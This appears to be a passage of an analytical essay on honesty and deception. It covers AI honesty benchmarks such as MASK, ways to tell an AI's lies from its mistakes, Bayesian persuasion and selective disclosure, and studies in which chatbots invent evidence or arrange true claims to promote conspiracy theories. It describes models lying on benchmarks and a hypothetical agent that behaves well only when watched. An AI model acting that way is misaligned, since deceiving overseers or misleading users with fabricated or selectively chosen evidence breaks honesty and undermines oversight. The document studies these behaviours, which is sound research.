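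The usual honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie, so it also gives credit for evasion. Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which ranks models on a private set of 500 examples, notes that the score rises when a model's beliefs are unclear, because a model with no settled belief has nothing to contradict. A thoroughly confused model could therefore look honest. Depending on the model, about 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or lack a clear belief.

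Many later models have done much better. Scores on the Scale Labs leaderboard run from about 42% to 96%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of around 45% for several models but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results. This honesty score only matched those of the best earlier Claude models, even though Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge where the previous best was about 46%.

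xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) adds a third test, for overconfidence. On a modified version of MASK, the rate of lying fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. On a separate set of expert-level questions, the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 58 percentage points to 19. An overconfident model can pass MASK easily, since it believes what it says.

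Some of the answers MASK counts as lies may not be lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt that casts it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. The model assured him that all was well, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would mark the answer dishonest, though the model seems to have been writing fiction. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a corrected grading that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, and reports rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Some of the drop from Grok 4.20's 27% may come from the new grading.

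A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think its belief about its identity had really changed. If so, it was mistaken, not lying, when it called itself Qwen, even though it would have answered correctly in another conversation. Ren and colleagues tried to keep prompts that change beliefs out of their benchmark. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This reasonably supports the benchmark's overall scores but leaves considerable doubt about any particular answer.

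### Looking for deception in the pattern of errors

Another way to tell a mistake from a lie is to look at how a model's errors vary. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du et al., 2025) gives the example of asking a model which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. If the model always says AMD, it is hallucinating. If its answers vary without a pattern, it is guessing. If it says Intel to most people but AMD to anyone who mentions being a loyal AMD customer, it appears to know the answer and to be hiding it.

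Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on puzzles about who can contact whom through a chain of acquaintances. One score measures whether a model's errors favour one kind of conclusion. The other measures how often a model gets a hard question wrong after correctly answering an easier related question that tests the relevant fact. They accept that neither score is enough alone, since a systematic hallucination can raise the first and random guessing can raise the second. They regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

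But an honest shortcut could produce the same result. Suppose a model loses track of long chains and assumes that the people in them are connected. It will answer the easy questions correctly and get many hard ones wrong, always in the same direction, without saying anything it believes to be false. Both scores rose with difficulty for most models, as we would also expect if the models were struggling.

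*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) uses mutual information to distinguish two kinds of agent that disappoint their owners. "Confusion" here means having the wrong goal, not a false belief. In the paper's example, two AI gardeners are supposed to grow native plants in a natural style. Alpha has come to think that beauty means geometry, and proudly plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta understands what its owner wants but prefers grass, which needs little work. It plants native flowers when the owner is watching and goes back to grass afterwards.

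In Alpha's case, the intended goal and the agent's actual goal share little information, but its behaviour reflects its actual goal whether or not anyone is watching. Beta's behaviour reflects its actual goal much less when someone is watching:

I(actual goal; behaviour | watched) ≪ I(actual goal; behaviour | unwatched).

Young admits that the two kinds of agent can look the same from outside, because people usually see only how an agent behaves when watched. In the garden example they would look alike only if the owner sometimes caught Beta out, since on an ordinary visit one garden would have tulips and the other native flowers. Young also acknowledges that nobody can directly observe the goals in the formula, and proposes an experiment with a simple simulated agent but doesn't report running it. The measure needs a population of agents with different goals, because a single agent's fixed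 goal has no uncertainty, which makes the mutual information between goal and behaviour zero.

The idea works better if we replace the goal with the state of the world, which does vary. Suppose a bribed inspector has a good tester and reports honestly whenever she knows that someone will check the car again. Her reports carry 0.53 bits about those cars and none about the rest. The reports of the inspector with the jammed tester carry 0 bits in both cases. Comparing announced checks with secret ones would therefore distinguish the two inspectors. Finding no difference would not prove that an inspector was sincere, though, because a careless cheat might cheat even when a check was announced.

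### One verdict or two?

The cases favour asking separately whether a message informed the listener and whether the sender wronged him, because the answers can differ. An honest inspector with a working tester informs the buyer and doesn't wrong him, while the bribed inspector wrongs him and doesn't inform him. The inspector with the jammed tester doesn't inform him either, but she may not have wronged him. Lackey's liar informs her hearer but, at least on many views, wrongs him by trying to deceive him.

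A buyer who paid for an inspection and learned nothing has a complaint whether the inspector was unlucky or bribed. That doesn't justify a single verdict on both cases, because the complaints differ. He can ask the unlucky inspector for a refund, whereas he can accuse the bribed one of fraud. Legitimate influence must give him no ground for either complaint, and mutual information by itself can support only the demand for a refund.

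The inspector with the jammed tester is a case in between. Her beliefs are sincere, but she may have had good reason to doubt them. If half of all cars are defective, a working tester that is right 90% of the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten in a row. After her first car she could hardly have known that the tester was jammed. By the tenth she should have checked it, and a buyer who came to her after that could fairly call her negligent.

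The most useful evidence about a sender comes from changing one thing at a time. If the reports improve after someone repairs the tester, the tester was at fault. If paying the inspector to say "defective" instead changes her reports, the money was influencing them. Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for AI systems, using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A researcher can change a model's evidence about what its listener believes, or change its incentives, and see whether it still makes the false statement. These tests can't settle every case, because the change may also alter the model's own beliefs, and training may have left it unable to recognise its own fabrications.

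## True reports chosen to serve the sender: what theory says

The inspector who runs ten tests and reports only the seven passes says nothing false, unlike the one with the jammed tester. Each of her statements also depends on the car, because she wouldn't have reported a pass if the car had failed that test. She misleads the buyer through her *selection rule*, her policy for choosing which of the things she knows to report.

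### Three heads out of ten

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses a coin example to make the problem easy to calculate. The coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and the two biases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on why she mentioned those three flips.

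Davis works out two of the possibilities in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. A coin that favours heads is twice as likely to land heads as one that favours tails, so each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. If the reporter would have told us about those three flips however they landed, we can treat them as a random sample, and the odds are 8 to 1 for heads. But if she reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they end up at 16 to 1 for tails.

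A third rule gives an answer in between. Suppose she names three heads whenever there are at least three. Her report then shows only that there were three or more, which happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70% of the time with the other coin.

| Which flips she reports | Odds (heads to tails) | Chance the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| The 4th, 6th and 9th, however they landed | 8 to 1 | 89% |
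| Any three heads, if there are three | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Every head and no tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

A listener who gets the rule wrong can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose she reports every head and no tails. A listener who knows this gains 0.54 bits of accuracy on average and can name the coin's bias correctly 86% of the time, while one who takes her reports for a random sample loses 0.78 bits. He almost always decides that the coin favours heads, so he is right about half the time, as he would have been without her. With more flips, she could mislead him further. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about a hundred tails, and reporting only those would be enough to convince a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails.

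*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the same point with a game show. A player picks the first of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens the second and shows that it is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the player didn't pick, the money is behind the third door two times in three. If he opens the second door whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the player has picked the one with the money, she should keep her first choice.

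The end of a list can be evidence too. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky describes someone listening to a clever arguer who makes only true points, all for one side. The listener's confidence should rise with each point, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, since that rules out any further points. In the coin example, if the reporter says "heads" once for each head she saw, without saying which flips they were, the listener's probability that the coin favours heads should rise from 50% to 50.4% after the first report, 52.7% after the second and 58.7% after the third. If she then stops, it should fall to 5.9%.

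### Why a listener who knows the rule can't expect to lose

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average, by the decider's own reckoning. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a paper Hosiasson published in 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof in Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, takes only a few lines. Let U(a,w) be how well act a turns out in state w, and p(w,m) the probability that the state is w and the message is m. Then

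Σₘ maxₐ Σ_w p(w,m) U(a,w) ≥ maxₐ Σₘ Σ_w p(w,m) U(a,w).

On the left, the listener picks the best act for the message she hears. On the right, she must pick one act for all messages, as she would without listening. The left side can't be smaller, because a listener can always ignore the message. It is larger if some message would lead her to a better act.

This covers selective reports as well as complete ones. A buyer who knows that his inspector mentions only passes can still learn from her, and at worst he can ignore her. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of evidence is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if and only if someone could produce the second by degrading the first. A selective report is a degraded copy of the inspector's full record, so the buyer would never expect to do worse with the full record, whatever he had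 to decide.

Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions. Getting the evidence must cost nothing and must not affect what the decision is about. He illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The same condition fails if a car dealer sees a buyer reading a favourable report and raises the price. The listener must also be sure that she will update correctly and then choose the best act. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's usual statement false because its presuppositions fail in some cases.

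The theorem's most important limit for true but selective reports is that it uses the listener's own probabilities. The man who mistook the reported heads for a random sample also expected to gain by listening, but his expectation was wrong because he was wrong about the selection rule.

### When silence gives everything away

If listeners know that a sender has evidence and wants to look good, the sender may be unable to hide anything. Suppose used cars are worth anything from nothing to £10,000, with every value equally likely. Each dealer has a certificate of his car's true value, which he can show or withhold but not forge. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would pay £5,000, the average value. Dealers with cars worth more than that would then show their certificates. The remaining cars would be worth £2,500 on average, so dealers with cars worth more than £2,500 would show theirs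 too. This would continue until only the owner of a worthless car had no reason to show his certificate, so buyers would take a withheld certificate to mean that the car is worthless.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom proved a version of it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. His statements can be as vague as he likes, provided they are true. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer does best to be extremely sceptical, and the salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

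The buyer can infer what the inspector left out only if he can tell that results are missing. If he knows that a standard inspection has ten tests, he will take a report of seven passes to mean that the other three failed. But seven passes sound excellent if he has no idea how many tests she ran.

Unravelling also stops early if some senders have nothing to report. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits this result to Ronald Dye, who showed in 1985 that sellers of poor goods can then hide among the uninformed. Suppose half the dealers have no certificate and buyers can't tell which ones. Buyers will pay about £4,140 for a car sold without showing a certificate, so dealers whose certificates show a lower value will keep quiet. A dealer with a £1,000 car therefore gets about four times its value without saying anything untrue. Buyers pay the right price on average. Much of the cost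 falls on the dealers who really have no certificate, who get £4,140 for cars worth £5,000 on average.

Costs have a similar effect. If every dealer has a certificate but showing it costs £500, dealers won't show certificates for cars worth less than £1,000. Hotz and Xiao (2006) found that unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers compare products more closely and force rival firms to cut their prices, so even the maker of a good product may prefer to say nothing. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed evidence from healthcare, education and finance and concluded that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice. One possible reason, which experimenters have tested directly, is that listeners aren't sceptical enough.

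### The prosecutor

A listener may not benefit even when the sender discloses every result, because the sender may be able to choose what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge, who knows this, convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question.

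With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |
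| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

When the result points to guilt, the judge knows that it is equally likely to be right or wrong, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the method as pooling, in which the prosecutor groups as many innocent people with the guilty as he can while still getting the judge to convict.

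The investigation gives the judge information but doesn't improve her verdicts. Her uncertainty starts at 0.88 bits. The investigation lowers it to zero for the 40 defendants it clears and raises it to 1 bit for the other 60, an average of 0.60 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.28 bits, and because she reads the evidence correctly, her beliefs become more accurate by the same amount. Without the investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she is still right in 70, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants but also 30 innocent ones.

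The value-of-information theorem allows this, since it guarantees only that she won't expect to do worse. The prosecutor reduces her expected benefit to zero and takes all the gain himself. A more informative investigation needn't help her either. Suppose she regards convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one, and so convicts only if she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor can then mix in only 3⅓ innocent people for every 30 guilty. His investigation now provides 0.72 of the 0.88 bits available, but by her own standard the harm from the wrongful convictions still exactly cancels the benefit of convicting the guilty. The evidence would be worth more to someone making a different decision, such as a detective deciding when to look for another suspect.

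The prosecutor's success depends on being bound by his choice of investigation. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out that if he could say whatever he liked, the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise assume that he can't distort or conceal a result once he has it. He is persuasive because he has to report results honestly. A car inspector could do the same by choosing a test that every sound car and many defective ones pass, then reporting each result truthfully.

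### When the listener doesn't know who is speaking

The judge knows what the prosecutor wants, but listeners are often less sure of a sender's motives, and hearing more from the same sender may not help. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies a sender, such as a doctor advising patients about a drug, who sees an endless series of clues about some fact and sends a message after each one. Suppose each clue is right 75% of the time. An honest doctor's reports will then be 75% favourable in the long run if the drug works and 25% if it doesn't. A doctor paid by the manufacturer makes 75% of her reports favourable either way.

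Suppose a patient starts out 50% sure that the drug works and 80% sure that the doctor is honest. If the reports settle at 25% favourable, he knows that the drug doesn't work. If they settle at 75%, the drug may work, or the doctor may be bought. His probability that it works rises to 83% and stays there however many more reports he hears, because the reports would look the same either way. On average, endless reports give him 0.61 bits of information about whether the drug works, out of a possible 1.

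Cheng and Hsiaw call this pattern *mimicking*. It is one form of *doublespeak*, their term for a sender's false messages that look like those another kind of sender would produce if the facts were different. In the other form, *mirroring*, the sender wants listeners to be wrong and reverses every clue. If 75% of the doctor's reports are favourable, either the drug works and she is honest, or it doesn't work and she is reversing the evidence. The patient who thinks she is probably honest ends up 80% confident that the drug works. Another patient, who gives her only a 20% chance of being honest, hears the same reports and drops to 20% confidence.

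The senders in this model can lie about their clues, but a doctor with enough studies could produce the mimicking pattern by reporting only true results. If 25 studies out of 100 favour the drug, she can report 24 of those and 8 of the others, so that 75% of the studies she reports are favourable. This works only if the patient doesn't know how many studies there are, as with the inspector's tests.

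Doublespeak works only because some senders are honest. If all senders wanted listeners to choose correctly, listeners could learn the truth, and if none did, listeners would ignore every message. Fact-checking doesn't remove the problem. When Cheng and Hsiaw let listeners pay to learn the truth, too few did so to affect senders' behavior. A sender's concern for her reputation can discourage doublespeak, but it can also leave all messages uninformative. Cheng and Hsiaw also found that a policymaker may prefer to allow a single message rather than endless ones, because a sender who reverses her clues sometimes tells the truth by accident when a clue is wrong, and those accidents average out over many messages.

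In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) note that listeners can do worse in such an equilibrium than if they all ignored the sender. This is consistent with Good's theorem. Each listener expects to gain, given his own estimate of the sender's honesty, but he can lose on average if the sender is more likely to be dishonest than he thinks.

Asking several senders helps only if they select facts differently. Davis imagines a community where members punish anyone who reports more than one fact that suits the rival faction for every three that suit their own. Everybody may be well-meaning and say only true things, but their omissions all favor the same side, so comparing their reports won't expose the bias. Davis suggests that people tell others how they filter. In the coin example, that would turn an average loss of 0.78 bits into a gain of 0.54.

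### Selecting what someone remembers

A persuader can also influence which evidence a listener remembers. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a person who remembers only some of his past observations. A persuader, perhaps through stories or advertisements, makes observations that favor one side easier to recall and those that favor the other harder. The person knows about this and corrects for it as well as he can, but he doesn't know how many observations he has forgotten.

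Leung proves that the correction works on average, in that no manipulation can change the person's average belief across everything he might have seen and recalled. Manipulation can even backfire, because someone who can't think of a single argument for a claim, when such arguments should come easily to mind, has reason to doubt the claim.

However, the manipulation can make people with many memories confident of something false. Suppose people have seen an average of ten flips of the coin that favours heads or tails by two to one. The number varies from person to person according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. They remember 90% of the heads and 10% of the tails. The right correction is then 3.85 bits against heads, however many flips a person recalls.

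Now suppose the coin favours tails, and someone has seen it land heads 10 times and tails 20 times. He will typically recall 9 heads and 2 tails, a balance of 7 bits for heads. After the correction, 3.15 bits remain, and he is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. With more memories he would approach certainty. If he recalled nothing, his confidence that the coin favours heads would drop from 50% to about 6%. In this example, people can become confident in the wrong answer once they are more than twice as likely to recall a head as a tail, because their memories then favour heads on average even when the coin favours tails.

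The person with 30 memories goes wrong because he corrects for a typical number of forgotten flips, and he has forgotten far more than that. Such people must be rare, or the averages would be wrong. In this example, only about one person in four million would have seen 30 flips or more. The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. If very large memories are less unusual, recalling many flips suggests having forgotten many, so the correction grows too. Leung can then no longer guarantee that the manipulation works on everyone with a large memory.

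The same arithmetic applies when a reporter passes on 90% of the heads and 10% of the tails to a listener who doesn't know how many flips there were. So if there were unusually many flips, the listener can become surer of something false as he hears more true reports, even if he knows the reporter's selection rule exactly.

### Should the belief be independent of the sender's aim?

These cases suggest adding a second requirement to the information criterion. *The message should not only make the listener's belief depend on the state but also keep it from depending on what the sender wanted.* In symbols,

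I(B;G|W) = 0.

Someone who already knows the state should not be able to learn anything about the sender's aim (G) from what the listener believes (B). *The Bottom Line*, an essay in the same series as Yudkowsky's on filtered evidence, illustrates this. A curious inquirer studies the markings on two boxes and writes down how likely it is that one of them holds a diamond. A clever arguer writes down whatever conclusion the box owner who bids more wants, so that conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

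To see what the test adds in the coin example, suppose half of all reporters name every head and no tails, because they want people to think the coin favours heads, and the other half do the reverse. A listener who knows each reporter's rule can work out all ten flips from either kind of report, so his belief doesn't depend on which kind of reporter he meets. If he instead takes the reports for a random sample, he comes to think the coin favours whichever side the reporter wanted.

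| Case | Information about the state, I(W;B) | Information about the aim, I(B;G\|W) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin reporters, listener knows their rules | 0.54 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin reporters, listener assumes a random sample | 0.53 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Half the inspectors honest, half bribed to say "sound" | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Judge who hears only the prosecutor | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Judge who hears the prosecutor in half of all cases and a neutral investigator in the rest | 0.58 bits | 0.48 bits |
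| Two honest teachers, one on engines and one on brakes | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Mutual information with the state is nearly the same for the first two listeners, although one gains 0.54 bits of accuracy and the other loses 0.78. The measure in the second column separates them completely. By that measure, selective reporting is also acceptable when the listener sees through it, which seems right, since nobody has misled him.

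The prosecutor passes the test if he is the only sender, because his aim never varies and so the judge's belief can't reveal anything about it. He fails once a neutral investigator, who always finds and reports the truth, handles half the cases. The test therefore requires comparing senders with different aims, or changing one sender's aim and seeing how the listener's belief changes. A sender must also inform the listener, because an inspector whose tester has jammed would pass the test even though her reports depend on neither the car's condition nor her wishes.

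In the last row, the test fails people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a car's engine and brakes are each equally likely to be sound or worn. One teacher wants her pupil to know about engines, and truthfully tells him the engine's condition. The other does the same for the brakes. Each removes one of the pupil's two bits of uncertainty. But anyone who knows the car can tell from the pupil's beliefs which teacher he had, so the teachers do as badly on the test as the reporters who fooled their listener. Every teacher has to choose a topic, which is a kind of selection. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that even firms and political campaigners who choose what to disclose to each person can leave both sides better off.

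The test also penalises effort. An inspector who is determined to keep dangerous cars off the road may check twice as carefully as one who doesn't care, so her customers end up with different and more accurate beliefs. Their beliefs depend on her aim because it made her better at her job. In Anna's case, the test at least gives the same answer as Breakey. She left out facts she thought would mislead Bob, and someone with other views on abortion would have mentioned them.

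A weaker requirement, which handles most of these cases, would let the belief depend on the sender's aim as long as the listener ends up at least as accurate as they would with a sender who lacked that aim. The careful inspector then passes, and so do the two teachers if a teacher with no favourite topic would also have had time for only one topic. The prosecutor fails, because a neutral investigator would have given the judge all 0.88 bits. But this requirement needs a neutral sender for comparison, much as Farquhar and colleagues need a default action, and someone has to decide how hard that sender would have worked. If the neutral investigator could run only a test that carried 0.2 bits, the prosecutor would pass.

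## True reports chosen to serve the sender: what experiments show

A listener who knows how a sender chooses her reports can allow for what she leaves out. Experiments can show whether real listeners do.

### What people make of silence

Economists study selective reporting with disclosure games, in which a sender decides whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then acts on what she reveals. If receivers assumed the worst whenever a sender kept quiet, senders would have almost nothing to gain by silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and that many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

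Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. Senders predicted receivers' actions correctly on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. Receivers' actions were also closely related to their stated beliefs, so they seem to have misjudged what silence meant, not just acted carelessly.

Buyers who are mostly sceptical can still overpay substantially. Suppose again that cars are worth up to £10,000 and every dealer can show a certificate for free. When a car has no certificate, buyers give 80% weight to the average value of the cars that dealers are actually hiding, and 20% to £5,000, the average of all cars. They will then pay about £1,670. The one dealer in six whose car is worth less than that shows no certificate. These hidden cars are worth about £830 on average, so buyers pay twice what they are worth.

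Receivers showed this lack of scepticism when they had no repeated feedback. A buyer who repeatedly learned what silent dealers were hiding would presumably lower his offers. But most people buy cars years apart, and someone who reads a one-sided leaflet about a tax may never learn what it left out.

### A simulated propagandist

The tobacco industry has used selective reporting as a strategy. In 1954, a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favouring the industry and cast doubt on research that didn't. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model of this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. The scientists and policymakers in the model are sets of rules, so the results show what would happen to listeners who followed those rules, but not how many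 real policymakers follow them.

In the model, an old treatment works half the time. A new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, they test whichever treatment they favour, share the results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers, who start sceptical of the new treatment, do no research and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse. All of these results are genuine, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists.

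Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lag slightly behind the scientists'. In many versions of the model, adding the propagandist makes the policymakers nearly certain that the old treatment is better, while the scientists become nearly certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers as updating rationally on the evidence they have, but they treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them, like the listener who takes a list of heads for a random sample of coin flips.

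The size of this effect can be calculated from the model's rules. Suppose 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients in every round. An average study provides 0.29 bits of evidence that the new treatment is better. By chance, though, 26% of studies have more failures than successes, and each of these provides an average of 0.88 bits of evidence that the old one is better. The propagandist can therefore pass on about five such studies each round, worth 4.6 bits in total. A policymaker who also listens to ten of the scientists gets only 2.9 bits from them in favour of the new treatment, so her odds that the old one is better roughly triple every round.

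Now suppose the policymaker knows that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable one. If the new treatment were worse, about ten studies would have been unfavourable. She has heard of only five, so the other 15 must have been favourable or tied. The propagandist's reports therefore give her 3.9 bits of evidence for the new treatment. The same true reports move a policymaker a long way towards the truth or away from it, depending only on whether she allows for the propagandist's selection.

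Policymakers who don't allow for it can protect themselves in other ways, such as consulting more scientists. In the example, a policymaker would have to listen to 16 of the 20 to make any progress towards the truth. She needs that many partly because she counts some studies twice, once when a scientist reports them and again when the propagandist does. If she noticed the repeats, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulations both ways and found similar patterns, though the propagandist was weaker when policymakers counted each study only once.

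Larger studies also help. With 100 patients in each study instead of ten, 13% of studies would favour the worse treatment, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in 1,000 would. A bigger difference between the treatments has the same effect, because it leaves the propagandist with fewer misleading results to share. But adding scientists can make things worse if policymakers still listen to the same number of them, because the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more to choose from.

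The propagandist can also run honest experiments and publish only those with convenient results. A propagandist with enough money for 1,000 patients does best to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the new treatment failed. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly support the new treatment. But sharing other people's results is cheaper and less risky, and Weatherall and colleagues argue that it is often more effective. Companies can also choose which questions get studied. The tobacco industry supported sound research on asbestos and lung cancer because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking.

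Selection can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. In another version of the model, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one study on each side in every round. Policymakers who rely on her eventually learn the truth, but often much more slowly than if she had picked two studies at random. The information view can explain this problem, which we would miss if we judged her reports only by her aims. Her rule makes the number of studies on each side the same whichever treatment is better.

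Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model alone can't prove that the tobacco industry changed public opinion in this way. They rely on historians for evidence that the industry used the strategy, and on the model for evidence that it could have worked.

### A chatbot that argues with true claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75 took part. They then exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

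The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. In the third, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth again allowed invented evidence and used four newer models, three of which appear in the table. An automated fact-checker with web access scored the chatbots' claims, and the last column shows how many of their claims supporting the theories it rated false.

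| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

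When the researchers told the fourth model, GPT-5.2, to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Confidence in the theories fell by 14 points on average.

In the first experiment, the chatbot's power to mislead did not differ significantly, on average, from its power to correct. But 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theories, compared with 7% when it argued for them. Participants rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased whichever side it took. If they didn't notice that it was arguing for a side, they had little reason to allow for what it left out.

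The instruction to be accurate made the chatbot much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected its ability to argue against them. Suppose someone starts at 50% on a false theory, is equally likely to meet the chatbot promoting it or the one arguing against it, and moves by the average amount. His average accuracy gain is −0.07 bits in the first experiment and +0.07 bits in the third. His belief still depends heavily on which chatbot he meets. The difference between the two was 25.7 points in the first experiment and 15.6 in the third.

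Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.6-point rise to *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The chatbot could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side to imply something false.

### How much of the rise came from selection?

The figure of 4.6 points understates the chatbot's effect when it did argue for a theory. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to do so, it didn't. Often it began by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Confidence in the theory fell by 14.4 points across that 14.8%, so the average rise in the other conversations must have been nearly 8 points. That is only about two-thirds of the rise standard GPT-4o produced when it was free to invent evidence, so requiring accuracy weakened the chatbot's arguments as well as making it argue for the theory less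 often.

False claims probably account for only a small part of those 8 points. Each conversation contained about 12 claims that a fact-checker could test, and if 5.9% were false, many conversations contained no false claims. If every claim had the same effect, the false ones would explain about half a point. But one invented document could persuade someone more than ten accurate details.

A comparison within each experiment also suggests that falsehoods weren't essential to raising confidence. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, confidence rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The second figure is almost the same as that experiment's overall average. However, the researchers didn't decide which conversations would be accurate. Some theories have more true facts in their favour than others, and people may find those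 theories easier to believe for other reasons.

A larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence on falsehoods. The researchers had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. In one part, a model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims than a model given the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the fabrication instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

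Messages with more information were more persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 percentage points in people's opinions. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling them to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. But this instruction also tended to make the most persuasive models less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

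Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the importance of quantity more directly. AI systems changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did, and their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to short replies at human typing speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. But practice also led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims without becoming significantly more persuasive, so quantity may not explain everything.

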